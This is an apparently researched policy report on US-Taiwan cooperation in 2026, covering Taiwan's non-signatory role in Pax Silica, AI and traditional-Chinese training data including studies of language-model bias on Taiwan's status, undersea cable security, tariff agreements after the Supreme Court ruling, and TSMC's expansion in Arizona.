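| Early February 2026 | 10 | Had endorsed the principles |
| End of June 2026 | 24 | "Non-signatory participant" |
| August 2026 | 25 | Listed as a priority economy for the customs scheme |

The State Department did not list Taiwan among the participants or guest contributors in its statement before the December summit, the Taipei Times reported, and people in Taiwan could easily conclude that Washington had pushed it aside. Helberg rejected that at a briefing a few days later, saying Taiwan "was at the table" and had taken part in the discussions on manufacturing and semiconductors.

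By the June summit, Focus Taiwan was calling Taiwan a "non-signatory participant". The label describes what Taiwan does but carries no defined rights, and the declaration has no such category.

### Why Taiwan has not signed

Helberg has given two official reasons for keeping Taiwan's role informal, though one is more convincing than the other. The United States did not want to duplicate the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue, and it wanted to leave room for "sensitive conversations".

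Duplication alone cannot explain much about why Taiwan has not signed. Japan signed despite its extensive economic security cooperation with the United States. The joint statement also tied the dialogue to Pax Silica within weeks, so the two governments evidently saw no harm in some overlap.

The second reason is more plausible. American and Taiwanese officials may want to discuss Chinese pressure, or the weak points of Taiwan's chip industry, without two dozen other governments present. But other signatories still hold private talks with Washington, and Taiwan could too, so this reason does not rule out signing the declaration either.

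In late December Helberg hinted at another obstacle. He said Taiwan might sign later if there were "a mutual coming of the minds on the text of the declaration", but he did not say which words were the problem. One possibility is the passage in which signatories hope to make "our nations stronger", since the United States and Taiwan avoided such language in the 2020 memorandum. But this is a guess, and the European Commission later signed on behalf of the EU, which is not a nation.

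Taiwan may have stayed a non-signatory because of the politics of accession rather than the wording. By signing, it would join other governments in a new international grouping. The first ten signatories all have diplomatic relations with Beijing, and none has them with Taipei. Some might have objected to a Taiwanese signature or feared that China would punish them for accepting it. Participation without a signature lets Taiwan's officials attend the meetings without the signatories having to decide whether to accept one. This explanation is an inference, and Helberg did not give it as a reason, but it fits the evidence better than duplication does.

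It also helps explain why Taiwan's path has differed from the EU's. Both were guests in December 2025, as was Canada. Six months later, the EU signed at a summit that Taiwan attended under its new label.

### What Taiwan gains and loses

Taiwan loses nothing legally by not signing, because the declaration gives signatories no enforceable rights. Taiwan can also still hope for access to AI technology, because the text extends that prospect to "trusted partners" without limiting it to signatories.

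Taiwan is eligible for the customs scheme without signing because it is on the State Department's list of countries and economies. When a bidder asked whether the scheme's money could go to countries that had not signed, such as Nigeria, the department replied that activities were limited to those on the list. The department has not promised Taiwan anything, however, and will choose later participants only after the Panama trial succeeds. Taiwan's exporters would have more reason than most to want a place, because they ship many of the chips and servers that the fast lane would carry.

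An informal role also gives Beijing less to attack. Taipei may not think a non-binding text is worth a confrontation over its name on the signature page.

Without a full signature, Taiwan mainly loses status. It has few chances to sign anything alongside Japan, Germany and the EU, and its government values them. In February, Taiwan's Presidential Office said even the bilateral endorsement demonstrated "shared commitment". It is unclear whether a full signature would make the island any safer.

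Taiwan may also have less influence if the initiative becomes more formal. At present the State Department designs the projects and approves the foreign participants, so signatories have little collective control and Taiwan loses little influence by not signing. The five working groups planned in San Francisco could change that by setting common rules, for example on which suppliers count as trusted. As a guest, Taiwan could advise on such rules but would have a weaker claim to a vote.

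Finally, as a guest, Taiwan depends on the host's invitation. The State Department left Taiwan off its published list once, in December 2025, and Helberg had to explain that Taiwan had been present. Leaving Taiwan off would have been much harder if it had signed.

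## What does the cooperation on AI and digital infrastructure consist of?

The dialogue's AI items cover joint work on hardware and robots, Chinese-language text for training models, AI systems for other countries, communications links and worker training. Most of the public detail comes from Taiwan's government, whose deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, attended the January talks. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Promotes Strategic Alignment for AI Development Amid Deepening Digital Cooperation* reports a consensus with senior US officials on AI governance, communications resilience and the digital industry. Much of what it lists is existing Taiwanese policy that predates the talks and that American agencies and companies could now join.

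### Two national AI plans

The ministry wants to align this work with Taiwan's Ten AI Initiatives and the US AI Action Plan. President Lai's government announced the Ten AI Initiatives, which run to 2028, in January 2026. According to the Stimson Center, they aim to spread the use of AI, train more specialists and add computing capacity in Taiwan. The government cites Taiwan's falling birth rate and shortage of workers as reasons for the plan. The supply of electricity and fresh water may limit it, since data centres need a lot of both. The Stimson Center suggests that the United States, with over 4,000 data centres, could take on some of the computing load.

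The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan is more outward-looking and calls for exporting complete packages of American AI hardware, models and software to allies. The two plans fit together well where Taiwanese factories build the servers for those packages, but less well on "sovereign" AI, which in Taiwan means AI trained on Taiwanese data and under Taiwanese control. An agency that builds its own model has less need for an American one, although it would probably still run the model on American-designed chips.

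### Robots, servers and cybersecurity

Companies would have to carry out most of the cooperation on AI hardware and robotics. American firms design chips and models, and Taiwanese firms make chips, servers and machine tools. At a machine tool show in March 2026, AIT's Raymond Greene proposed combining Taiwan's manufacturing strengths with American technological expertise, the Taipei Times reported. The president of the Industrial Technology Research Institute attended the January talks, so the institute may take part in any projects the government supports.

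Supply chain cybersecurity matters because an attacker who cannot break into a data centre may find it easier to tamper with a server's built-in software or steal a chip design at a supplier. Cooperation would mean that the two sides warn each other of attacks and agree on security requirements for suppliers. According to Focus Taiwan, Greene named cybersecurity in September 2026 as one of many areas in which American and Taiwanese chip companies work together. But he was describing commercial ties, most of which would exist without the dialogue.

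### Why Taiwan wants its own training text

The most unusual item on the agenda is a "trustworthy" collection of text in traditional Chinese for training language models. *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) explains that people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau write Chinese in traditional characters, while mainland China uses simplified ones. Software can convert one set into the other, but differences in vocabulary remain. A computer mouse, for example, is *shubiao* on the mainland and *huashu* in Taiwan.

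A language model learns to predict text, so it tends to pick up the words and claims most common in its training data. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, an open collection of web pages for training models, and found that 85% were in simplified characters. Among documents that mentioned Taiwan, the simplified ones were 3.7 times as likely to contain Beijing's political terms, such as "reunification of the motherland". The difference was about as large among pages with the same type of web address. Still, more than four in five documents that mentioned Taiwan contained none of the political terms Ko looked for, from either side. FineWeb-2 is also only a stand-in for the data companies use, which they seldom publish.

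There is good evidence that models absorb mainland vocabulary. Lyu and colleagues gave 11 models the definitions of 110 things that have different names in Taiwan and on the mainland, and asked for each name 15 times in traditional characters and 15 times in simplified. When asked in traditional characters, the models repeatedly gave the mainland name for an average of 37.5 of the 110. When asked in simplified characters, they repeatedly gave the Taiwanese name for an average of only 4.4. Even the two models built for traditional Chinese gave mainland names by mistake more often than Taiwanese ones.

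Those models are now old, and the bias did not appear in every task. When the researchers asked them to choose a job candidate from a list of names, most favoured Taiwanese names over mainland ones.

Newer models also seem to understand Taiwanese usage about as well as mainland usage. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about regional expressions. The average score was 60.9% on Taiwanese expressions and 58.1% on mainland ones. The questions differed between regions, so the small gap means little, but the scores give no sign of a particular weakness with Taiwanese expressions. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, had the best score on the Taiwanese questions, 81.9%, which was close to the human average of 83.4%. A model can evidently understand a Taiwanese word and still tend to use the mainland one when it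 writes.

### How models answer questions about Taiwan's status

Political framing is a separate problem from vocabulary, and the evidence on it comes largely from Ju-Chun Ko, an adjunct professor who has a stake in the matter as a member of Taiwan's legislature. In February 2026, Ko asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in traditional Chinese and in English for *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either.

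Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models answered differently depending on the language. That figure looks too high, because it includes Qwen3 Max and Meta's Llama 3.3, which passed and failed the same questions in both languages. Ko also scored the answers, and failed any that contained phrases such as "One China principle". In the October study, Ko acknowledged that such rules had mostly penalised the models closest to Taipei's position for attributing Beijing's claim to Beijing or denying it.

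The October study has a stronger design. Ko took 14 pairs of opposing statements from an earlier study by Hsiao and wrote eight more. Ko then converted them from traditional to simplified characters without changing the words, and measured how likely a model was to answer "yes" to each statement. The probability that Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company Nvidia, would affirm that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China was 0.91 in simplified characters, 0.06 in traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Over 16 pairs about sovereignty, on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's), the model scored +0.58 in traditional characters and +0.05 in simplified ones. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no gap, so the difference was not just due to the model being worse at reading simplified text.

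A compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next leaned towards Beijing in both scripts and in English, most strongly in simplified characters.

The model's answer also depends heavily on the exact wording. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", Nvidia's model affirmed the statement in simplified characters with a probability of only 0.23. Mainland writers rarely use that name for the current government, so the sentence may no longer resemble the stock phrase the model had learned.

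### What the text collection could change

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs launched its Sovereign AI Training Corpus in December 2025, a month before the talks. Soon after the January talks, the ministry reported that more than 200 agencies had contributed over 3,000 datasets on subjects such as art, vocabulary and historical artefacts. The datasets totalled 1.1 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Ko says Taiwan's strict copyright law may be one reason models are trained on too little Taiwanese text. Official material may be easier to release than books or newspapers.

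American developers would decide whether to train on the text that Taiwanese agencies supply. Leading models are trained on trillions of tokens, so the collection's 1.1 billion would be a very small share of their training data. The collection could be more useful for adapting a finished model to Taiwanese usage, or for testing one.

More text from Taiwan seems more likely to improve models' vocabulary than to change their political answers. Nvidia's model already rejected Beijing's claim when answering in traditional characters, and more traditional text might not change its answers in simplified ones. Chinese developers would also still have a legal reason to keep their models close to Beijing's position, because Chinese rules forbid public AI services from generating content that would "undermine national unity".

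### Trusted AI for other countries

The digital ministry says the two sides also explored how to promote trustworthy AI in third countries, but it does not define "trustworthy". The term probably means systems without Chinese suppliers. For example, a Latin American government might buy Taiwanese-built servers running American models, perhaps with a loan from a US agency. The American AI Action Plan favours exports of this kind, as do the governments that signed the AI opportunity declaration at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026.

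The cooperation appeals to Taiwan partly for diplomatic reasons, because few governments recognise it and technology projects give its officials a reason to work with those that don't. Buyers may care more about price, and many Chinese AI models are free to download.

### Undersea cables

AI services hosted abroad and Taiwan's wartime communications with its allies depend on the same international links. If the cables failed during a war, a hospital or ministry that used a model in an American data centre could lose access to it. A model running in Taiwan could keep working as long as it had power, which is another argument for the computing capacity in the Ten AI Initiatives.

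Taiwan had 15 international and 10 domestic submarine cables at the end of February 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Releases 2025 Submarine Cable Damage Analysis Report*. Over four years, seven or eight incidents a year damaged cables within 24 nautical miles of the coast. Ships dragging their anchors caused 38.3% of these incidents, including three of the seven in 2025. Two of those three involved foreign ships under flags of convenience, which are registered in countries with which their owners have little connection. Further out, earthquakes are the main danger, and one at the end of 2025 disrupted six major international cables in quick succession.

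In the best-known case, in February 2025, Taiwan's coast guard detained the Hong Tai 58, a Togolese-flagged, Chinese-crewed cargo ship that had been lingering near a damaged cable (Ford (2025), in *Taiwan detains China-crewed ship after undersea cable cut*). The cable linked Taiwan to the Penghu Islands. A court sentenced the captain to three years in prison for deliberately damaging it (Collins (2026), in *Cutting the Line*).

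Beijing denied responsibility. It accused Taiwan of "manipulating" the case before the facts were clear, according to Reuters' *China says Taiwan ‘manipulating’ undersea cable cutting before facts clear*. In December 2025, according to a Reuters report that Collins cites, Beijing announced that its own investigation had found that Taiwanese smugglers controlled the ship.

Hsu (2026), a former Taiwanese legislator, told a US congressional commission that China is running a sabotage campaign against the cables. The conviction supports part of this claim, because it established that the captain acted deliberately, but it does not prove that Beijing ordered the sabotage. The evidence is weaker still in other cases, such as that of a Chinese work barge that damaged a cable off Dongyin, one of the Taiwan-governed Matsu Islands, in March 2026. Investigators suspected that the damage happened during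 a salvage operation (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan probes suspected damage to Matsu subsea cable by Chinese vessel*, 2026). Taiwanese prosecutors dropped the case against the barge's captain in July for lack of evidence (Focus Taiwan, *Chinese barge captain not prosecuted over Dongyin subsea cable damage*, 2026).

More recent activity could be preparation for a conflict. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, citing a company that analyses ship-tracking data, reported that at least four Chinese survey ships have repeatedly slowed, stopped or changed course above Taiwan's cable routes since May 2026. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, in *台海開戰恐被先斷網？* (2026), one Taiwanese official confirmed the analysis, while another said only that intelligence gathering could not be ruled out. Survey ships also study the seabed for scientific reasons, and none of these ships is known to have cut a cable.

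Taiwan has responded to cable damage mainly through its own laws. Amendments to seven acts took effect in January 2026, allowing the authorities to confiscate ships used to damage cables and tightening the rules on ships' tracking signals. The government also subsidises new cables, and Chunghwa Telecom, the island's largest operator, has joined two international maintenance agreements. American help would be most useful for surveillance and repairs, but the ministry promises only to work with the United States and its allies on "trusted connectivity".

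### Satellites and open networks

Satellites in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, offer a back-up to undersea cables, which ships' anchors can damage. Taiwan has opened 19 frequency bands for satellite services, and the digital ministry plans to explore cooperation with American operators. Satellites carry far less data than cables, so in a crisis they would serve the government and emergency services before ordinary users. Relying on an American operator would also give a private company some control over Taiwan's communications in a war.

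Open networks are meant to reduce mobile operators' dependence on a single supplier. An operator traditionally buys the radios, computers and software for its base stations from one company, such as Huawei or Ericsson. An open network uses standard connections between these parts, so operators can combine equipment from several makers. This suits Taiwan, whose manufacturers could sell radios and servers that run American software. 6G is still in development, so the two sides could also try to write such connections into its standards from the start.

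### Training workers

Officials have not said who would teach at the proposed AI Academy or who would pay for it. Taiwan's July 2025 guidelines on the skills needed to apply, develop and research AI could serve as the basis for its curriculum. The guidelines use certificates from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia as reference points, so an academy that followed them could train people to standards American employers recognise.

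Work on chip education has gone further, though outside this dialogue. Also in January, officials at a US-Taiwan education dialogue in Taipei agreed on a three-year plan that includes university cooperation to train chip workers. In May a Taiwanese higher education foundation and an association of American state colleges signed a letter of intent to create a Semiconductor Education Alliance for exchanges, joint research and internships (Taiwan's Ministry of Education's *U.S.–Taiwan Semiconductor Education Alliance Launched at Higher Education Networking Event in Florida*). AIT helped organise the forum where they signed it.

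The two extra scholarships AIT announced in August are few compared with Taiwan's target of training 60,000 chip specialists by 2030 (Han, 2026, *Taiwan aims to train 60,000 IC specialists by 2030*). The private gift to the University of Arizona may matter more to the United States, since TSMC is expanding in Arizona and needs engineers who can work with its Taiwanese staff.

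## How do the talks relate to chip production and the 2026 tariff deals?

The dialogue has no power over tariffs or where companies build chip plants. American and Taiwanese trade negotiators bargained over both in separate talks, which had two main results. AIT and TECRO signed an investment memorandum on 15 January 2026, twelve days before the dialogue's sixth round, and the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) on 12 February, sixteen days after it.

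These deals involve far larger commitments than anything the two sides discussed at the dialogue. But much of their content had not taken effect by early December 2026, because the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the ART was meant to reduce and Taiwan's government then held the agreement back from the legislature.

### Who negotiates what

| Subject | American side | Taiwanese side | Main result |
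|---|---|---|---|
| AI supply chains, drones, coercion | State Department (Jacob Helberg) | Ministry of Economic Affairs (Kung Ming-hsin) | January joint statement |
| Tariffs and market access | US Trade Representative (Jamieson Greer) | Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun; chief trade negotiator Yang Jen-ni | ART |
| Investment in US chip production | Commerce Department (Howard Lutnick) | Cheng and Yang | Investment memorandum |
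| Tariffs on chips under Section 232 | Commerce Department investigates, president decides | Cheng seeks quotas and exemptions | Still pending in June 2026 |

Section 232 is a US law that allows tariffs on a category of imports on national security grounds. It matters more to Taiwan than the general tariff rate because chips and related parts make up about 70% of US imports from Taiwan, according to an American expert CNA quoted in June 2026.

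The same two bodies, AIT and TECRO, sign the documents in all of these channels, and Kung, who co-chaired the dialogue, also speaks for the government on chip production and changes to Taiwan's tariff law. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the United States will give Taiwan preferential treatment on chip tariffs, "taking into account Taiwan's economic and national security alignment". The dialogue is one place where Taiwan can show that alignment, for example by endorsing Pax Silica, though no official has described the January statement as a condition of the tariff terms.

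The dialogue can also deal with practical obstacles to the investments, such as a shortage of trained workers or the double taxation of investors. It cannot change the amounts or the quotas.

### The investment memorandum

The memorandum offers Taiwan lower tariffs in return for investment in the United States. Its main terms appear in the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a fact sheet issued on the day of signing.

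Taiwanese chip and technology companies are to make new direct investments of at least $250 billion in American production of advanced chips, energy and AI. Taiwan is also to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help smaller suppliers follow the chipmakers and build a full supply chain. A credit guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower cannot, so it costs the guarantor little unless loans go bad. Adding the two figures to get $500 billion would therefore mix company spending with loans that Taiwan only guarantees.

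In exchange, the United States agreed to lower its "reciprocal" tariff, the general tariff Trump had imposed on most trading partners in 2025, from 20% to a maximum of 15% for Taiwanese goods. The same 15% cap applies to Section 232 duties on Taiwanese car parts and timber products, while generic medicines and aircraft components are exempt from the reciprocal tariff. The two sides also plan industrial parks in the United States, and Taiwan is to make it easier for American firms to invest in its chip, AI, defence technology, telecommunications and biotechnology industries.

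The $250 billion has no deadline. Cheng said the companies would decide the timing, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). The companies did not sign the memorandum, and the Taiwanese government cannot simply order a listed firm such as TSMC to build a plant abroad. It can offer cheap loans, and the United States can threaten tariffs on firms that do not build there.

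It was also unclear in January whether the $250 billion included the $165 billion that TSMC had already pledged to invest in the United States. TSMC raised its pledge to $265 billion in July 2026. If the full pledge counts, TSMC alone has exceeded Taiwan's target. If only the $100 billion added in July counts, the remaining $150 billion still has to come from other firms and later TSMC projects. The Commerce Department's use of the word "new" favours the stricter reading, but the fact sheet does not give a starting date.

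### How the chip quotas would work

The memorandum sets quotas that link duty-free chip imports to construction in the United States. Under the terms the US Department of Commerce published, a Taiwanese company adding chip capacity in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during the approved construction period. It pays a reduced rate on imports above that quota. Once the plant is finished, the company can import up to 1.5 times its new US capacity duty-free.

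Suppose a company builds a plant that can process 100,000 wafers a year (a wafer is a silicon disc on which a plant makes many chips at once). The company could import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free during construction and 150,000 after completion.

The company can sell as many wafers duty-free in the American market after finishing the plant as before. The number it can import from Taiwan without duty falls from 250,000 to 150,000, but the plant can supply another 100,000 from inside the United States, making 40% of the total American-made. Lutnick has used the same percentage as a target for moving Taiwan's supply chain. The match may be a coincidence, since the fact sheet does not explain how the negotiators chose the multiples.

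The units in this example are assumptions. The fact sheet refers only to "capacity" and does not mention wafers or a yearly period. The choice of period could change the quota's value several times over. If construction takes three years and the quota renews annually, the company could import 750,000 wafers' worth in that time. If the quota is a single allowance for the whole construction period, the company could import 250,000, or about 83,000 a year.

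Wafers would also be a crude unit for the quota, because a wafer of the newest AI chips is worth many times more than one of simple chips for household appliances. A company might try to earn its quota with a cheap plant and use it to import expensive chips. The rules would have to prevent that and specify how to count chips that enter the United States inside servers or phones.

An exemption from a broad US chip tariff is worth little until Washington imposes the tariff. It had still not done so on 12 June 2026, according to *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). Cheng said she had asked the American side to agree the quotas and the list of exempt products before it imposed the tariff, and that until then, "the later the better". Five months after the signing, the two sides were still negotiating the details that determine the quotas' value.

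Taiwan did get some of its other Section 232 terms. At the end of May the United States announced preferences for goods other than chips, backdated to 1 May, according to Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS. The preferences cap duties on car parts at 15% and exempt certain products made from steel and aluminium.

### The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade

The ART turned the tariff part of the January deal into a full trade agreement and added many Taiwanese concessions. Taiwan is to remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers on American goods, accept cars built to American safety and emissions standards without further requirements, and accept medicines and medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. It also plans to help increase purchases of American goods between 2025 and 2029: $44.4 billion of liquefied natural gas and crude oil, $15.2 billion of aircraft and engines, and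 $25.2 billion of power and other industrial equipment. These total almost $85 billion.

In return, the United States promised to charge Taiwanese goods its normal duty or 15%, whichever is higher. Taiwanese officials call this "not stacked" because the 15% includes the normal duty. For example, a product with a normal duty of 4% would face a total duty of 15%, compared with 24% under the old system, which added 20% to the normal duty. A product with a normal duty of 18% would face 18%.

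The agreement exempted 1,735 categories of Taiwanese goods from the reciprocal tariff, and a US executive order exempted another 337 for all trading partners. Together, the exemptions would have lowered the average tariff to 12.33%, according to official estimates Focus Taiwan reported in March.

The ART needs approval from Taiwan's legislature to enter into force, as the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) explains. Taiwan's negotiators did not want their exporters to wait for the vote. Cheng said the American side asked to cut tariffs only after it, and Taiwan objected. Taiwan News reported that the United States agreed to make the reductions by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, its official gazette, while the legislature was still reviewing the text.

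### The Supreme Court ruling and its aftermath

On 20 February, eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law Trump had used for the reciprocal tariffs. The ruling left a gap in the US side of the deal, because the ART defined the 15% rate by reference to one of the executive orders behind those tariffs.

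The Trump administration has since rebuilt its tariffs under other laws. It first charged 10% on imports from around the world under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs for up to 150 days. The US Court of International Trade declared that tariff unlawful in May, according to *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a report by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. The tariff nevertheless remained in force until it expired on 24 July.

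New duties began the same day under Section 301 of the same act, which lets the US Trade Representative respond to unfair trade practices after an investigation. They cover 60 trading partners that supply more than 99% of American imports, according to *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The official reason is that these economies do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour.

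Taiwan received the lower of two rates, 10%, while Japan, China and many others received 12.5%. One condition for the lower rate was a ban on imports made with forced labour, according to USTR (2026), and Taiwan had promised such a ban in the ART. Focus Taiwan reported that Chang Chien-yi, president of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, also attributed the lower rate partly to Taiwan's efforts to meet American concerns about forced labour. Taiwan may therefore already have gained a small advantage from the agreement, even though it is unratified.

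The July duties are relatively mild for Taiwan in other ways. The 10% is not added to goods whose normal duty is already 10% or more, as Cheng explained in フォーカス台湾's *米国が新関税発動 台湾には10％適用 MFN税率には上乗せなし* (2026). Goods already subject to Section 232 tariffs are exempt, according to EY's *USTR finalizes Section 301 forced labor tariffs on 60 economies* (2026).

Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reported Cheng's immediate warning that 10% was not the final rate. The final rate also depended on a second Section 301 investigation, into whether Taiwan and other economies had built more factory capacity than the market justified. This investigation seemed inconsistent with the investment memorandum, since one part of the US government was complaining of too much Taiwanese manufacturing capacity while another was pressing Taiwanese firms to build more in the United States.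 Liu Pei-chen, an economist at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, expected makers of older types of chip to be more at risk than makers of the most advanced ones, because worries about overcapacity centre on older chips.

On 25 November 2026 the administration announced its findings and proposed tariffs on 14 economies. Taiwan's rate would be 15%, including the normal duty. Japan, South Korea, the EU and Switzerland would pay the same rate, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026). Cheng said the next day that the new duty would not be added to the forced-labour duty.

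| Period | Legal basis | General US tariff on Taiwanese goods |
|---|---|---|
| First announced, April 2025 | IEEPA | 32% |
| From August 2025 | IEEPA | 20% on top of normal duties |
| Agreed in January and February 2026 | IEEPA | 15% including normal duties |
| After the ruling, to 24 July 2026 | Section 122 | 10% |
| Since 24 July 2026 | Section 301 (forced labour) | 10%, with relief where the normal duty is 10% or more |
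| Proposed for 2027 | Section 301 (excess capacity) | 15% including normal duties |

The ruling gave many Taiwanese exporters a lower rate than the one their government had negotiated, at least for a while. If the November proposal is adopted, the general rate will rise from 10% to 15%, and Taiwan will lose its small advantage over Japan.

Taiwan's government still presented the proposal as good news, with some reason. The administration set headline rates of 20% to 40% for the 14 economies, then capped them at the levels in its trade deals. India's rate would be 17% if it concludes a deal and 25% if not, and Vietnam's would be 20% or 35%. Greer told CNBC that the caps were consistent with the past year's agreements. The ART's 15% rate has therefore outlasted its original legal basis, although the United States could presumably withdraw the cap if Taiwan abandoned the agreement.

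The new tariffs may also be harder to overturn. In *From IEEPA to Section 301*, the law firm Steptoe says the forced-labour duties may be easier to defend in court than those under IEEPA or Section 122, because they rest on a different statute and a fuller investigative record. ING bank analysts quoted in the Reuters report concluded that American protectionism was "becoming increasingly difficult to unwind" even as its legal justification kept changing.

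### Why Taiwan's legislature has not voted

On the day of the sixth round, Taiwan's cabinet confirmed that the legislature must approve any trade deal with the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal requires legislative approval* (2026). The government at first planned to move fast. Legislators could have begun reviewing the ART as early as 12 March, the Taipei Times reported, and the two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party, promised to speed up the review. The government needed their support because together they hold a majority.

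The Supreme Court ruling disrupted the timetable. Focus Taiwan reported that Wang Hung-wei, a KMT legislator, called the situation "very chaotic" and asked the government to "explain clearly" whether the agreement was still in effect. The leader of the Taiwan People's Party wanted new talks.

If legislators had approved the ART in March, Taiwan would have committed itself to cutting its own tariffs in return for an American rate that no longer had a legal basis. By waiting, the government withheld its concessions until the United States had re-established its side of the deal. The delay has cost Taiwan's exporters little so far because the general US tariff has been lower than the agreed rate. It has hurt American exporters, including carmakers waiting for duty-free entry to Taiwan.

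Under the latest timetable, which Cheng gave on 26 November, the government will send the ART and the investment memorandum's text to the legislature together once the United States has completed the excess-capacity procedure and confirmed the 15% rate, according to Newtalk. Kung added that tariff cuts on American cars would need a further change to Taiwanese law after the agreement enters into force. The two sides do not need to sign the agreements again, according to *美國301關稅是什麼？*, a guide by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網.

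The public can comment in the American procedure until 5 January 2027, hearings begin on 25 January, and Taiwan expects a final decision in January or February, according to 東森美洲電視's *美對台301關稅待定案* (2026). Cheng also expected Taiwan to keep its exemptions. The November proposal lists 2,232 exempt items, compared with 1,735 in the ART.

The legislature may be less welcoming in 2027 than it was in February 2026. On the day before Cheng's announcement, both opposition parties urged the government not to let the coming local elections distract it from the tariff problem, while legislators from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party argued that the signed agreements had already settled the 15% rate (應, 2026, *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告*). None of these statements is a refusal to approve the ART, but the opposition will be able to examine the investment pledges as well as the tariffs, and the pledges are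 more controversial in Taiwan.

### How much production has moved to Arizona

Chip production in the United States has grown, but from a low base. The US share of the world's wafer production fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, according to the Commerce Department. TSMC's plants in Phoenix, Arizona, are the main Taiwanese attempt to reverse that decline.

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process. Nanometre figures are now labels for generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones. By the end of 2025, TSMC was producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. As of January 2026, it planned to start making 3-nanometre chips at a second Arizona plant in the second half of 2027, and to make 2-nanometre chips and their successors at a third, which was already under construction.

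In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned US investment to a total of $165 billion, covering six chip plants, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. Packaging joins finished chips to each other and to memory, and AI processors depend on it. When Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Arizona-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, TSMC still did its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so an AI chip made in Phoenix could still have to be shipped across the Pacific before it could be used.

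The July 2026 increase to $265 billion is in planned spending, which can take years to result in chips. The first plant took more than four years to go from announcement to volume production. In January 2026, TSMC's factories in the United States and Japan together still brought in only a small portion of its revenue, according to Focus Taiwan.

TSMC is also expanding at home. Focus Taiwan reported in July 2026 that the company would build three more advanced packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan. This supports Cheng's description of the American investments as an "extension and expansion" of Taiwan's industry rather than a relocation. But the American share of TSMC's capacity could still rise, which worries people who think the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island.

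### Three measures behind the 40% dispute

The United States and Taiwan openly disagree about how much of the industry should move, though they have not always meant the same quantity. Lutnick told CNBC in January that Washington aimed to have 40% of Taiwan's supply chain in the United States. Kung replied the next day that this would not happen even under the new agreement. In a television interview in February, Cheng called moving 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity "impossible", saying Taiwan had built its supplier network over decades and could not relocate it.

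American officials also aim for the United States to make 40% of the advanced chips it needs, which is a much smaller demand than moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity there. Suppose the world makes 100 units of advanced chips, of which Taiwan makes 90 (roughly its current share), and American buyers need 50 (a made-up figure). Plants in the United States would have to make 20 units to meet 40% of American needs, but Taiwanese firms would have to shift 36 units to move 40% of Taiwan's capacity. Taiwan could refuse to move that much capacity and still help the United States meet its domestic target.

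The calculation also depends on whether the industry grows. New American plants could meet the target for US domestic needs without Taiwan closing any plants. Lutnick's target is a share of Taiwan's whole supply chain, so it gets harder to reach each time TSMC adds a plant in Taiwan.

Kung offered a third measure, the economy ministry's projection that Taiwan will still produce about 80% of chips at the 5-nanometre generation or better in 2036. That leaves about 20% for the rest of the world, so 40% of Taiwan's advanced capacity could not have moved to the United States by then. The United States could still make 40% of the advanced chips it needs at home, provided its demand is no more than about half of the world total.

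TSMC's own forecast is somewhat higher than Kung's. In April 2025 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona once it completed the $165 billion plan. The two forecasts cover different generations of chips, and Wei did not give a year, so both could be right. The extra $100 billion could push the American share higher, depending on how much TSMC builds in Taiwan over the same period.

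### Trump's charge that Taiwan "stole" the industry

Trump has repeatedly accused Taiwan of stealing the American chip business, including in October 2026. According to China.com, a Chinese news portal, he told Fox News in a phone interview that Taiwan had taken the American market by making chips cheaply. If that was the substance of his complaint, he was describing price competition rather than theft.

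The history does not support the word "stole" either. Taiwan's government licensed its early chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers to the United States for training. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987 to make chips that other companies designed. American firms such as Nvidia chose to become its customers, which spared them the cost of building their own plants.

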